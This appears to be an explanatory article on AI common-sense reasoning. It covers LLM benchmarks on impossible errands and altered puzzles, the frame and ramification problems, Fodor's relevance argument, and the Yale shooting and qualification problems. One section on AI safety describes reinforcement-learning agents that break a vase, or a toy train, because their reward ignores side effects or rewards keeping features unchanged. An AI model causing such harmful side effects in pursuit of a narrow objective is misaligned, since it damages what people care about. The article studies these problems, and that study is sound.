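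Most of these scenarios describe errands that somebody could complete by choosing the right option. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, July 2026) uses 1,145 requests that cannot succeed, such as fuelling a battery-electric car at a petrol station. Each request includes numbers that could prompt a calculation, but the right response is to point out the problem rather than supply a plan. Claude Opus 4.7 scored highest of the 12 models, with 54.8%, followed by GPT-5.5 with 45.5%. Eight models scored below 30%, and scores fell as the number of irrelevant figures rose.

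Wu and colleagues then tested whether the models lacked the knowledge. They took answers in which four models had mentioned the problem but complied anyway, and asked each model about the underlying fact without the surrounding task. More than 90% of each model's new answers were right, so in those cases the model clearly had the knowledge. The result is much weaker evidence about answers that never mentioned the problem. These made up 31.1% of answers from Claude Opus 4.7 and 59.0% of answers from MiniMax-M2.7, the lowest scorer.

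Wu and colleagues rewrote and selected requests that a strong model had failed, and they warn that the low scores don't estimate how often such failures occur in everyday use. Every request is also impossible, so a model that objected to everything would score 100%. DeepSeek V4 Pro, the most selective model on CORE-100, scored only 14.4% on these requests, so choosing between two labelled options is evidently a different task from interrupting a calculation the user has asked for.

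Another model graded these answers, a common practice with a known weakness. Li and colleagues had GPT-5.4 grade 480 CORE-100 answers whose correctness they already knew. When the prompt included the hidden condition, GPT-5.4 marked as wrong 95 of 96 correct answers to the versions without that condition. When the prompt included only the question, the right answer and the response, it made no errors. CORE-100's own scores come from a simple program that reads the chosen letter.

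Grading is a bigger problem in Oka's *Evaluating Large Language Models on the Frame and Symbol Grounding Problems* (2025), where GPT-4o graded all the answers, including its own. Oka gave models ten facts about a city, including a café, a broken-down car, a building close to collapse and delayed trains, and asked which ones mattered for a walk to the library. In a second instruction, Oka closed the path near the café and added a train journey to a museum, which made the delays relevant. Over five trials, OpenAI's o3 averaged 53.6 points out of 60, GPT-4o 47.0 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 41.0, while several small open models scored close to zero. Unlike the car wash question, Oka's prompt also listed the candidate facts and included an instruction to sort them.

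None of these studies covers the models released in autumn 2026. The newest scores here are from July.

### Famous puzzles with one thing changed

Altered versions of well-known puzzles test whether a model uses a condition stated in the text or repeats a remembered solution. *LLM+AL* (2025) included several of McCarthy's variants of the missionaries and cannibals puzzle. OpenAI's o1-preview solved the original but failed when there was an oar on each bank. Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.0 Ultra solved none of the 14 solvable problems in the set. Many of GPT-4's wrong plans left missionaries outnumbered, usually within the first three moves, although the prompt clearly prohibited this.

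Those three older models all solved an ordinary river-crossing puzzle that takes seven moves but failed a variant that takes six. This looks like recall, though single results are unreliable. GPT-4 failed the original missionaries puzzle but solved a version in which the travellers may exchange hats, a change that doesn't affect the minimum of eleven crossings.

*Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025) used famous puzzles that writers had edited to make the answer trivial. In one example, about a row of 100 lockers, Gemini answered 10 to both the original and the edited version. A model that can reproduce the solution to the hard puzzle can presumably solve the trivial one, so this is good evidence of a failure to use the text. It can't be used to estimate how common such failures are, because the writers had instructions to keep editing until large models gave the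 old answer.

*GIM* (2026), a collection of test problems from May, contains a more recent example. A traveller who weighs 60 kg has to cross a river on a raft that holds 70 kg, with a wolf and a goat of 10 kg each, a cabbage and a dove of 1 kg each, and the usual restrictions on who may be left with whom. Holding the dove provides 5 kg of lift. The traditional puzzle takes seven crossings, but three are enough here, because the traveller can take the wolf, the cabbage and the dove first, return alone, and fetch the goat. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Muse Spark averaged 0.796 on this puzzle. The scoring gives partial credit, so this doesn't mean they solved it 80% of the time.

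People who write river-crossing tests also make mistakes. *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) reported that reasoning models broke down on a related puzzle as the number of travellers grew. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) pointed out that the puzzle has no solution for more than five pairs when the boat holds three, so some of the failures were inevitable. The original researchers replied that most models already broke down at three pairs, where a solution takes only 11 moves. Their reply supports the finding for small puzzles, but the scores for more than five pairs don't measure the models' ability.

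### Is the question off-distribution?

The answer depends on how often the training data contained anything similar, and for most of these models nobody outside the company can inspect those data. Zhao, Uppaal and colleagues avoided this difficulty in *Shattered Compositionality* (2026) by generating all the data for some small models themselves, so they knew exactly how the test data differed from the training data. They trained the models to sort four numbers of three or four digits, and found errors under controlled shifts in the test data. A typical error mixes two similar inputs, so that 4661 and 4658 come out as 4668 and 4651.

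We can only infer how the car wash question relates to the training data. Its words are ordinary, and so is the fact that a car wash needs a car, but the combination of a very short trip and an object too large to carry may be rare. If it is, the question resembles the rare foggy photographs that barely affected a classifier's test score. The distance curves fit this account, because walking short distances and driving long ones is right for most errands. But they would also fit a model that had seen many errands like this one and still learned to give distance too much weight.

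The original wording is certainly less rare than it was. Opper's undated poll, *I want to wash my car*, still recorded 36 of 49 votes for walking. In another version of Opper's poll, the model Sonar Pro chose to take the car, and its answer mentioned the "AI car wash test" and the usual mistake. A model that gets this exact question right may now be repeating an article about it, so new errands make a better test.

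## The frame problem: saying what an action leaves unchanged

The river puzzle and the car wash question leave out things that must be true before an action. A planning program must also work out what is true after the action, and most of that was already true before it. McCarthy and Hayes (1969) ran into this difficulty in *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence* when they tried to prove that one person could telephone another.

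Person p wants to talk to person q. The plan is to look up q's number in the phone book and then dial it. McCarthy and Hayes wrote seven premises, which amount to the following:

- p has a phone book, and q is listed in it.
- Anyone who looks up a listed person in a phone book then knows that person's number.
- If q is at home and p has a telephone, dialling q's number puts them in conversation.
- q is at home, and p has a telephone.

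The premises don't imply that the plan works. The last one describes the moment before p opens the phone book, and none covers the later moment when p dials. In some logical models of the premises, q goes out while p is turning the pages, and in others the telephone vanishes.

McCarthy and Hayes repaired the proof by adding to the second premise that when p looks up a number, q stays in the same place and p keeps whatever p had. They called these additions "quite ad hoc". The first is not always true, because q could go out while p is looking up the number.

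### Situations, actions and 10,000 axioms

In their notation, a situation s is the complete state of the universe at an instant. Nobody can describe a situation completely, so a knowledge base holds only some facts about each one. A fluent is a fact or quantity that can vary between situations, such as whether p has a telephone. result(p, a, s) is the situation that results when p performs action a in situation s. This situation may never occur, but being able to refer to it is useful for comparing plans.

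The premises include has(p, Telephone, s₀), where s₀ is the initial situation. To apply the dialling rule, the proof needs has(p, Telephone, s₁), where s₁ is the situation after p has looked up the number. In logic, s₀ and s₁ are just two names, so a fact about one implies nothing about the other unless an axiom connects them.

A frame axiom states that a particular action leaves a particular fact unchanged. McCarthy and Hayes noted that n actions and m fluents might require m × n frame axioms. With 50 actions and 200 fluents, that is up to 10,000 axioms. If each action changed four fluents, the maximum would fall to 9,800. Each additional action could require nearly another 200.

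Most frame axioms would be too obvious for anyone to think of writing down. In *Reasoning about Noisy Sensors and Effectors in the Situation Calculus*, Bacchus, Halpern and Levesque note that an object's colour stays the same when somebody opens a door, goes for a walk or elects a new prime minister of Canada. Each of these actions needs its own axiom about colour.

Frame axioms can also have exceptions. Dropping a vase leaves it unbroken only if it isn't fragile. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, moving an object leaves its colour unchanged unless somebody moves it into a pot of paint. Whoever writes the axioms therefore has to think of their exceptions too.

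McCarthy and Hayes suggested borrowing a feature of programming languages. When a program executes the instruction x := 5, the variable x takes the value 5 and every other variable keeps the value it had. They proposed attaching a set of fluents to a "frame" and describing each action by the fluents it changes, with the rest presumed unchanged. Going from x to y would then be an assignment to one variable:

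location(p) := tryfor(y, x)

Here tryfor(y, x) equals y if p can reach y, and x if something blocks the way. McCarthy and Hayes saw that some fluents change independently in certain circumstances and depend on one another in others, but they did not pursue this complication.

McCarthy and Hayes also sketched a rule that would let a program conclude that a statement is probably true if it is normally true and consistent with the other statements. The rule resembles the defaults that Reiter defined about a decade later.

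### One axiom for each fluent

*The Frame Problem in the Situation Calculus* (Reiter, 1991) offers a solution, described in its subtitle as "A Simple Solution (Sometimes)", that uses ordinary logic and needs no defaults. Reiter drew on earlier ideas of Haas, Schubert and Pednault.

Take a robot that may or may not be holding a cup. Suppose that picking up the cup is the only action that makes the robot hold it, and that putting it down and dropping it are the only actions that end this. Reiter's method replaces all the frame axioms about holding the cup with one successor state axiom. For any action a that is possible in situation s:

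Holding(do(a, s)) ↔ a = pickUp ∨ [Holding(s) ∧ a ≠ putDown ∧ a ≠ drop]

The expression do(a, s) is the situation after action a, ↔ means "if and only if", and ∨ means "or". In words, the robot is holding the cup after an action if the action was picking it up, or if the robot was already holding it and did not put it down or drop it. The table follows a robot that starts with empty hands.

| Action | Picked up the cup? | Held it before, and neither put it down nor dropped it? | Holding it afterwards? |
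|---|---|---|---|
| Open the cupboard | no | no | no |
| Pick up the cup | yes | no | yes |
| Walk to the table | no | yes | yes |
| Put down the cup | no | no | no |

The axiom doesn't mention cupboards or walking, but it determines what happens to the cup in both cases because the variable *a* stands for any action. The knowledge base must also include the fact that actions with different names are different. Otherwise, a program couldn't rule out that walking is a way of dropping the cup.

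The general form, for a fluent F, is:

F(do(a, s)) ↔ γ⁺(a, s) ∨ [F(s) ∧ ¬γ⁻(a, s)]

Here γ⁺ is the full set of conditions under which an action makes F true, and γ⁻ is the full set under which an action makes F false. The right-hand side follows from three assumptions: F is true after an action if γ⁺ holds, F is false afterwards if γ⁻ holds, and F never changes in any other way. So if F is true after an action, either it was false before and the action made it true, or it was true before and the action did not make it false.

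The conditions can describe circumstances as well as actions. In an example from Bacchus and colleagues, an object is broken after an action if it was fragile and somebody dropped it, if a bomb exploded next to it, or if it was already broken and nobody repaired it.

A domain with 200 fluents needs 200 successor state axioms instead of up to 10,000 frame axioms. Each axiom gets longer with the number of actions that affect its fluent, but most actions affect few fluents. Reiter also showed how to derive the axioms automatically, so a writer only has to supply each action's effects.

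Unforeseen events can violate the third assumption, that F never changes in any other way. Suppose a child takes the cup out of the robot's hand. If the writer didn't list this among the ways of losing a cup, the program concludes that the robot is still holding it. In the telephone example, a missing axiom stopped the proof, which alerted McCarthy and Hayes to the gap, but a missing cause in a successor state axiom produces a definite, false prediction. Treating the listed causes as complete is similar to applying the closed-world assumption to causes of change.

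Adding the fact that the robot's hand is now empty doesn't correct the mistake either. It makes the knowledge base inconsistent, just as the one about the car became inconsistent when somebody added that the battery was dead. The writer must add the new cause to the list of effects and derive the axiom again, which is easy once somebody knows the cause.

Standard versions of the notation make some causes hard to add. Brachman and Levesque (2005) listed "only known actions" among its limitations, meaning that it cannot represent hidden actions by others or unnamed events. The child's action would have to appear in the program's own record of events.

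Bacchus and colleagues relaxed a different restriction, that each action has one certain result. A robot that tries to move 0.7 metres may move 0.8. They represented this as an action advance(x, y), where x is the distance the robot intends to move and y is the distance it actually moves. The robot chooses x but does not directly control y, so it assigns probabilities to the possible values of y. A successor state axiom then gives the robot's new position in terms of y. This handles errors whose form the writer of the axioms knows in advance, but it would not cover a case such as somebody lifting the robot off the floor.

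### The spoon in the cup

A complete list of each action's direct effects can still leave out most of what the action changes. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's example, a robot takes a teacup out of a cupboard, and a spoon resting in the cup moves too, though the robot didn't act on the spoon directly.

One remedy is to list moving the cup as an action that changes the spoon's location. But the spoon also moves if the robot carries a tray with the cup on it, or pushes a trolley with the tray on it. People know that a thing inside a container goes where the container goes, and don't learn each case separately, so it's natural to write this as one general rule.

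The rule conflicts with the successor state axioms. Suppose the robot moves the cup to the table, and the axiom for the spoon's location lists only actions that move the spoon directly. By that axiom, the spoon is still in the cupboard. But nobody took the spoon out of the cup, so it is still there, and by the general rule it is on the table. It can't be in both places, so the knowledge base again has no logical models.

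This is the ramification problem. An action's indirect effects depend on how everything is arranged when it happens, and nobody can list them all. Bacchus and colleagues explained that general rules can imply effects that aren't listed, which makes the assumption of a complete list false, so they assumed that there were no such rules. Other researchers have worked out how to derive the hidden effects of some kinds of rule and build them into the successor state axioms. This handles the spoon example if the knowledge base includes the rule about containers. But a system can have the relevant facts and still miss an effect. In a story by Dennett, a robot knows that a bomb is on a wagon but doesn't infer that pulling the wagon will move the bomb too.

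### "Substantially solved"

Six years before Reiter's paper, McCarthy (1985) told an AI conference that he considered the frame problem "substantially solved", but that he wouldn't be surprised if it came back.

The solution he had in mind used circumscription. One axiom stated that a block is in the same place after an event as before it, unless something is abnormal, and another did the same for colour. Further axioms specified which events are abnormal in these respects, such as moving a block, which is abnormal with respect to its location. The program then assumed as little abnormality as the facts allowed. Each property needed one axiom about staying the same, however many actions there were. McCarthy himself introduced the slide with these formulas as the "alleged solution".

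The Yale shooting problem soon showed that his caution was justified. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, a full solution also has to handle simultaneous actions, actions with uncertain results, continuous change and indirect effects. The encyclopedia calls the technical problem more or less solved because researchers eventually produced several methods that work well enough for logic-based AI. It also notes that the technical problem doesn't come up in the daily work of researchers who build robots without any symbolic description of the world.

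### Dennett's robots

In his 1984 essay *Cognitive Wheels*, Dennett introduced the wider frame problem with a story about three robots. The first, R1, learns that its spare battery is in a room with a time bomb. The battery is on a wagon, so R1 pulls the wagon out of the room. The bomb is also on the wagon. R1 has this information but hasn't worked out that pulling the wagon would bring the bomb out too.

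Its designers then build R1D1, which deduces the side effects of its plans before acting. It has just proved that pulling out the wagon won't change the colour of the walls, and has started to prove that the wheels will turn more times than there are wheels, when the bomb explodes. The third robot, R2D1, labels each implication as relevant or irrelevant and ignores the irrelevant ones. It is still outside the room, adding thousands of implications to its list of those to ignore, when the bomb explodes.

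R1 missed an indirect effect, like a robot that overlooks the spoon in the cup. Successor state axioms would help R1D1 somewhat, because a program that uses them needn't prove anything about the walls until a query involves them, but the axioms don't determine which queries to make. R2D1 was supposed to solve that problem, but its method required it to examine every implication before dismissing it.

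Many AI programs save time by updating only the facts an action is meant to change. The AI researcher Drew McDermott called this the "sleeping dog" strategy. A robot that uses it to fetch a teacup updates the cup's position without checking for a spoon that might have moved with it. This is sensible for most errands, but it could have led R1 to update the battery's position but not the bomb's.

Dennett acknowledged that McCarthy and Hayes had meant something narrower. He used their term for what Hayes called "the whole pudding", the problem of planning in real time in a changing world, because he suspected that solutions to the narrow problem might only move the difficulty elsewhere. His example was making a midnight snack, which depends on a vast number of facts that nobody thinks about, such as that mayonnaise doesn't dissolve knives and that beer poured into a glass is no longer in the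 bottle. But if somebody told him that the turkey was poisoned, he would change his plan at once. He thought that anyone who studies thought has to explain this sensitivity, and he credited AI researchers with discovering the problem.

Philosophers have since moved further from the original problem. Wheeler (2008), in *Cognition in Context*, defined the frame problem as the difficulty of explaining how "non-magical systems" respond to what is relevant in a given context. His definition doesn't mention what an action leaves unchanged.

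### Fodor's argument about relevance

Fodor asked in 1983 how a robot's program could determine which beliefs to reconsider after an action. The Stanford Encyclopedia presents his argument roughly as follows.

1. After an action, a thinker has to revise the beliefs that the action affects.
2. Any belief could turn out to be affected, so no boundary drawn in advance will contain all the relevant ones.
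3. A thinker with an enormous number of beliefs can't check them all after every movement.
4. A computer program therefore needs some other way of finding the relevant beliefs, and nobody has explained what that could be.

Fodor concluded that this was a fundamental barrier to explaining thought as computation. He compared the robot's difficulty in knowing when to stop thinking to Hamlet's.

A list of relevant facts for each action wouldn't answer the argument, because relevance depends on the purpose. If the robot takes the cup out of the cupboard to make tea, it matters that somebody can now fill the cup, but if it is cleaning the shelf, the bare patch left behind matters more. A programmer could write a separate list for each purpose, but the robot would have to recognise which purpose and circumstances applied, and the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued that this leads to an endless regress.

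Murray Shanahan, a computer scientist who wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on the frame problem, accepted part of this. A search engine can find every page that mentions both "banana" and "mandolin" among billions in a fraction of a second. This weakens the third step, because it shows that having access to everything doesn't require looking through everything. But someone has to choose the two words first, and Fodor's difficulty is explaining how a thinker would choose them.

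Shanahan's own answer, developed with Bernard Baars in 2005, removes the central process that decides what is relevant. Instead, many specialised processes run in parallel, and each checks whether its own information is relevant to the current situation. A shared "global workspace" then combines their contributions into a sequence of states. In Dennett's story, a process concerned with explosives could flag the bomb while another was planning the wagon's route, and no process would have to go through the colour of the walls and the number of wheels.

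This is a plausible answer to the problem of time, since the processes run simultaneously, but it is less clear that it answers Fodor's question about relevance. Each specialist process still needs some way to detect that its information matters, and a connection that none of them detects will never reach the workspace. Fodor could say that the problem has only moved from one process to many. But people miss such connections too, and a theory of human thought shouldn't imply that they never do.

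Others emphasized human limits. Novice chess players, for example, often fail to see the consequences of a move, although all the information is on the board. Fodor replied that such limits don't explain how people restrict what they consider. Steven Pinker, in *So How Does the Mind Work*, objected that Fodor had set the standard too high, because his examples of finding distant connections came from the achievements of scientists over millennia, and ordinary common sense does much less. If so, the gap between people and computational models may be smaller than Fodor thought. The poisoned turkey example still needs explaining, though, because it doesn't require scientific genius.

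Fodor also argued against the assumption that most things stay the same when somebody acts. He defined a "fridgeon" as any particle that exists while his fridge is switched on, so switching on the fridge turns every particle in the universe into a fridgeon. As Shanahan pointed out, logic can describe this concisely. An axiom like the one for the cup is enough, with switching on and switching off as the only relevant actions. But whether "most things" stay the same depends on which facts we count, and neither logic nor the axiom explains why we should count colours and positions but not fridgeons. The person who writes the knowledge base usually makes this choice without noticing.

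### Rewards that mention only the task

The same choice arises in AI safety. In reinforcement learning, a program, usually called an agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward, a score that its designer defines based on what happens. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) describes an agent that has to move a box across a room with a vase of water in the way. If the reward depends only on the box, the agent will probably knock over the vase.

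A very small difference in reward is enough to make the agent break the vase. Suppose the agent earns 1 for delivering the box and loses 0.01 for each step, and that going round the vase takes three extra steps. Breaking the vase then earns the agent 0.03 more than going round it. The designer could add a penalty for breaking the vase, but the agent might also damage the walls or short-circuit an electrical socket, and it may not be feasible to identify and penalise every possible disruption.

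In a footnote, Amodei and colleagues remarked that this seems intuitively related to the frame problem. Both involve a very long list of things that should stay as they are. But McCarthy and Hayes couldn't prove that the telephone would still be there, whereas this agent may correctly predict that the vase will break. Its reward doesn't depend on the vase, so more accurate predictions, or a more compact way of making them, wouldn't stop the agent from breaking it.

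One general remedy is to penalise change:

total reward = task reward − λ · d(s, s₀)

Here d(s, s₀) measures how far the present state s differs from the initial state s₀, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. Amodei and colleagues saw that an agent with this reward would also resist changes it hadn't caused, including the actions of other people. It is better to compare the present state with the state that would have resulted if the agent had done nothing. But doing nothing can be harmful, for example when the agent is already carrying a heavy box.

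The measure d raises Fodor's question about fridgeons in practical form. A spinning fan counts as constantly changing if the state records the position of its blades, and as unchanging if the state records only that the fan is on. The designer has to choose which facts count before the penalty can be useful.

Another option is to penalise the agent's influence over its surroundings. Amodei and colleagues considered a measure called empowerment, which is roughly how much information the agent's choice of actions can convey to its future surroundings. Empowerment doesn't measure harm well, because a button that cuts off power to a million houses counts for at most one bit, the same as any other button with two settings. An agent with such a penalty might even destroy the vase so that it could no longer choose to break it later.

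### Learning from the state of a room

Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019), in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, tried to infer what should stay unchanged instead of asking a designer to specify it. They reasoned that people have usually been living or working in a room before a robot arrives. If Alice has been walking around the room and a vase there is still intact, she probably took care not to break it.

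Suppose Alice would break the vase on half of her trips across the room if she didn't care about it, and on one trip in a hundred if she did. After one trip, an intact vase is about twice as likely if she cares. After four trips, it is about fifteen times as likely (0.96 against 0.06). An intact vase is therefore stronger evidence that she cares the more trips she has made. The carpet isn't evidence either way, because it looks the same whether or not she minded walking on it.

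Shah and colleagues turned this into an algorithm called Reward Learning by Simulating the Past. It describes the world with a list of features f(s), such as the number of broken vases, and supposes that Alice's reward is a weighted sum of them, with weights θ. For any choice of θ, it calculates the probability that Alice would have left the room in its present state s₀:

p(s₀ | θ) = sum of p(τ | θ) over every history τ that ends in s₀

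The calculation assumes that Alice nearly always chooses the best action when much depends on it, and acts almost at random when little does. The algorithm then searches for the weights that make s₀ most probable and adds them to the reward the designer specified:

θ_final = θ_Alice + λ · θ_specified

They tested this in small simulated grids, in each of which the specified reward could leave out something Alice wanted. They compared it with a robot that followed only the specified reward and with two kinds of penalty. One applied to any deviation from the initial features. The other, relative reachability, applied to actions that made it harder to reach states the robot could have reached had it done nothing. "Partly" in the table means that a method succeeded only if the penalty was small.

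| Test | Specified reward only | Deviation penalty | Relative reachability | Inferred from the room |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a door without breaking a vase | no | yes | yes | yes |
| The same, with a moving toy train that must not be broken | no | no | yes | yes |
| Collect apples, with no reward specified | no | no | no | yes |
| Keep the train supplied with batteries, when the reward includes this | yes | partly | partly | yes |
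| Keep the train supplied with batteries, when the reward omits this | no | no | no | yes |
| Avoid a vase that was far from Alice's route | no | yes | yes | no |

The deviation penalty failed with the toy train for the reason Amodei and colleagues had given. The train's position was one of the features, so the robot immediately broke the train to stop its position from changing. Both penalties failed in the harder battery test because they counted using a battery as damage. The inferred reward did better because one battery had already been used and the train was still running, which suggested that Alice was willing to use batteries to keep it running.

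In the last test, the vase stood far from any sensible route from Alice's starting point to her goal. She would have left it intact whether she cared about it or not, so the algorithm gave broken vases a weight near zero and the robot walked through it. When the algorithm was not given Alice's starting point, its calculation included routes on which an indifferent Alice would have broken the vase, and the robot avoided the vase.

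Knowing how long Alice had been in the orchard also mattered. If the algorithm assumed that she had been there far longer than she had, it inferred from her two collected apples that she probably didn't much want apples. This error did less harm to its conclusions about what to leave alone.

Shah and colleagues explicitly compared their problem to the frame problem. A reward usually specifies what to do but may omit what not to do, just as a description of an action may omit what it leaves unchanged. They hoped to infer the missing part automatically, but acknowledged that their method had limits beyond the small grids. For example, people want the atmosphere to contain oxygen, but they don't have to work to keep it there, so an algorithm that looks for the results of human effort wouldn't infer this preference.

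The tests also relied on features that the researchers had written by hand, and on a complete description of how each action changed the grid. The algorithm inferred that Alice disliked broken vases, but only after the researchers had included the number of broken vases as a feature. It would have given no weight to a scratch on the floor that wasn't a feature, however carefully Alice had avoided making one.

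## The Yale shooting problem: one set of axioms, two predictions

McCarthy's proposed solution to the frame problem assumed by default that a fact stays true through an event unless the event is abnormal for that fact. Steve Hanks and Drew McDermott, at Yale, tested this default on a story with three events. Somebody loads a gun, waits, and then fires it at a man who was alive at the start. People expect the man to die, but Hanks and McDermott (1986), in *Default Reasoning, Nonmonotonic Logics, and the Frame Problem*, showed that McCarthy's method doesn't predict this. A revised version, *Nonmonotonic logic and temporal projection*, followed in 1987. The 1986 paper doesn't name the victim, but Baker and Ginsberg (1989), in *Temporal Projection and Explanation*, called him Fred.

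### Four axioms and two timelines

Let S₀ be the situation at the start, S₁ the one after loading, S₂ the one after waiting and S₃ the one after the shot. T(f, s) means that fact f is true in situation s. Ab(f, e, s) means that event e, happening in situation s, is abnormal with respect to f. The axioms are:

1. T(alive, S₀): Fred is alive at the start.
2. ∀s T(loaded, result(load, s)): the gun is loaded after somebody loads it.
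3. ∀s [T(loaded, s) → Ab(alive, shoot, s) ∧ T(dead, result(shoot, s))]: a shot from a loaded gun kills Fred, and is abnormal with respect to his staying alive.
4. ∀f ∀e ∀s [T(f, s) ∧ ¬Ab(f, e, s) → T(f, result(e, s))]: a fact stays true through any event that isn't abnormal for it.

No axiom makes waiting abnormal, so Hanks and McDermott intended every fact to persist through the wait. Circumscription, which minimises abnormality, allows two timelines.

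| | Fred dies | The gun becomes unloaded |
|---|---|---|
| S₀, at the start | alive | alive |
| S₁, after loading | alive, gun loaded | alive, gun loaded |
| S₂, after waiting | alive, gun loaded | alive, gun not loaded |
| S₃, after the shot | dead | alive |
| What is abnormal | Ab(alive, shoot, S₂) | Ab(loaded, wait, S₁) |

We get the timeline in which Fred dies by working forwards. If we assume that loading is normal with respect to Fred's being alive, he is alive in S₁ by axiom 4. If we assume that waiting is normal too, he is still alive and the gun is still loaded in S₂. The shot is then abnormal by axiom 3, and he dies.

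Reasoning backwards from the shot gives the other timeline. Assume first that the shot is normal with respect to Fred's being alive. By axiom 3, the gun can't be loaded in S₂. But it was loaded in S₁, and by axiom 4 it would have stayed loaded if waiting were normal. So waiting must have been abnormal, and Fred survives.

Some abnormality is unavoidable, because the shot is abnormal if the gun is loaded in S₂, and the wait was abnormal if it isn't. Each timeline has just one abnormality among its three events, so neither can have fewer. Circumscription ranks one logical model above another only if its abnormalities are a proper subset of the other's. Here neither set contains the other, since one holds only the abnormal shot and the other only the abnormal wait. Counting abnormalities wouldn't help either, because each timeline has one. Circumscription does eliminate other timelines. If Fred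 has a heart attack during the wait and the gun stays loaded, both the wait and the shot are abnormal, and the first timeline's abnormalities are a proper subset of these.

A program may conclude only what is true in both timelines. It can deduce that Fred is alive after the wait, but not whether he survives the shot.

Reiter's earlier example had two conflicting default rules, but the shooting problem has only one, whose instances conflict with each other. This surprised Hanks and McDermott. They found the same two outcomes in Reiter's default logic and in a third logic, which McDermott had helped to invent. Changing the notation for time made no difference.

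An undecided answer is sometimes correct. McCarthy argued this in January 1986 in *Notes on "Temporal Reasoning and Default Logics"*, his reply to an earlier report on the problem. Suppose that Quakers are normally pacifists, that Republicans normally aren't, and that Nixon is both a Quaker and a Republican. McCarthy thought circumscription should leave open whether Nixon is a pacifist, since it could still answer other questions, such as whether he is conservative. He acknowledged that this didn't answer the main problem. The shooting problem is different because nobody doubts what happens to Fred, whereas the facts about Nixon don't settle whether he is a pacifist.

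Reiter thought of default reasoning as choosing one coherent set of conclusions and keeping it until new information forces a change. A program that did this could choose the timeline in which Fred survives and predict, without indicating any uncertainty, that firing the gun is harmless.

### Preferring later abnormalities

The two timelines differ in when the abnormality occurs. Yoav Shoham proposed assuming normality in chronological order, so that anything abnormal happens as late as possible. The wait comes before the shot, so this rule eliminates the timeline with the abnormal wait and leaves the one in which Fred dies.

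Kautz, in *The Logic of Persistence*, turned this preference into a formula like McCarthy's. He compared timelines by their changes, the moments at which a fact stops being true. One timeline is at least as good as another if each of its changes either also occurs in the other or comes later than some change that occurs only in the other. The timeline in which Fred dies meets this condition because his death comes later than the unloading, which occurs only in the other timeline. The timeline with the unloading doesn't, because the unloading is missing from the timeline in which Fred dies, and no earlier change occurs only in that timeline.

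In the same paper, Kautz gave an example where his own rule fails. He leaves his car in the parking lot in the morning and later sees from his office window that it has gone. If changes happen as late as possible, the car was there until just before he looked. But somebody could have stolen it five minutes after he parked, and he has no reason to think that it vanished in the last five seconds.

The preference for later abnormalities works for the gun because causes come before their effects, so a program that follows it usually avoids inventing causes. The missing car requires reasoning from an effect back to a cause at an unknown time, and the preference doesn't help with that. Kautz concluded that persistence needed "a richer theory of causation". Hanks and McDermott also doubted the rule, because if several years passed between the wait and the shot, it would be reasonable to assume that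 the gun was no longer loaded.

Thielscher described another failure, based on a suggestion by Erik Sandewall. Somebody parks a car in a neighbourhood where a prankster puts potatoes in tailpipes. After a while, the car's tailpipe may or may not contain a potato, so we shouldn't predict either that the engine will start or that it won't. Shoham's method assumes that an obstacle is absent unless the program can prove it is there, so it predicts that the engine will start.

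### Minimising causes

Another repair changes what the program minimises. In *Formal Theories of Action (Preliminary Report)*, Lifschitz (1987) wrote axioms stating which actions cause which changes, and showed that simple forms of circumscription then give the right prediction in the shooting problem.

The knowledge base now contains general causal statements, such as that loading causes the gun to be loaded and that shooting causes death if the gun is loaded. These hold whether or not the gun is loaded on a particular occasion, so a program can't remove any of them by supposing that the gun became unloaded. To conclude that the gun became unloaded during the wait, it would have to add another cause, that waiting unloads guns. The timeline in which Fred dies needs only the causes already listed, so it is now the only minimal one.

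Reiter's successor state axioms, which list everything that can change a fact, remove the need to minimise anything when the program makes its prediction. For this story they could be:

Loaded(do(a, s)) ↔ a = load ∨ [Loaded(s) ∧ a ≠ unload]

Alive(do(a, s)) ↔ Alive(s) ∧ ¬[a = shoot ∧ Loaded(s)]

Waiting isn't unloading, so the gun is loaded after the wait, and Fred is not alive after the shot. There is only one timeline.

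Suppose somebody sees Fred walking about after the shot. The successor state axioms can't accommodate this, just as they couldn't accommodate the child taking the robot's cup. If we add the observation to the original four axioms, along with a statement that nobody is both alive and dead, the only timeline left is the one in which the gun became unloaded during the wait. This timeline made no sense as a prediction, but it is now a reasonable explanation. A good repair should therefore avoid predicting it by default but still allow it when an observation calls for it.

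By 1989 the Yale shooting problem had drawn so many responses that Baker and Ginsberg found it hard to imagine what another could contribute. They wanted to handle both prediction and explanation, and proposed that whether a situation is abnormal shouldn't depend on how it came about.

### Potatoes, glue and anomalous logical models

McCarthy's use of circumscription for the qualification problem has the same flaw. In Thielscher's example, somebody tries to put a potato in a car's tailpipe and then start the engine. We expect the potato to go in and the engine not to start. That timeline contains one obstacle, to starting the engine. In another minimal timeline, the potato turns out to be too heavy to lift, so it never reaches the tailpipe and the engine starts. This timeline also contains one obstacle, so circumscription doesn't rule out either one.

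*The Qualification Problem*, a later paper by Thielscher, calls such unintended results anomalous models and credits Lifschitz with discovering them in 1987. Its example is a robot that can move a block or glue it to the table. Once the robot has glued the block down, it can no longer move it, and the knowledge base counts this as an abnormality. A program can avoid that abnormality by supposing that the gluing fails because the glue is unusable, the gripper is broken, or the block is already stuck for some unknown reason. A broken gripper or a stuck block would also prevent the robot from moving the block. As a result, each action is impossible in at least one minimal model, and the robot can't conclude that it can do either.

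The axioms cover what would happen if the robot used the glue, even if it never does. Adding a true description of gluing to the knowledge base therefore stops the program from concluding that an unglued block will move, which makes it less able to plan for such blocks.

Thielscher's repair treats "this action is blocked" as a fluent. The program assumes that no action is blocked at the start. After that, a blocked action stays blocked and an unblocked one stays unblocked, unless some event changes this. For the potato, the knowledge base includes a chain of causes:

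potato in the tailpipe → tailpipe clogged → starting the engine blocked

The program compares only the abnormalities present at the start. The expected timeline has none, while the anomalous one has a potato that is too heavy and a blocked action. The empty set is a proper subset of any other, so the program prefers the expected timeline. It doesn't count the engine's later failure against that timeline, because a known action caused it.

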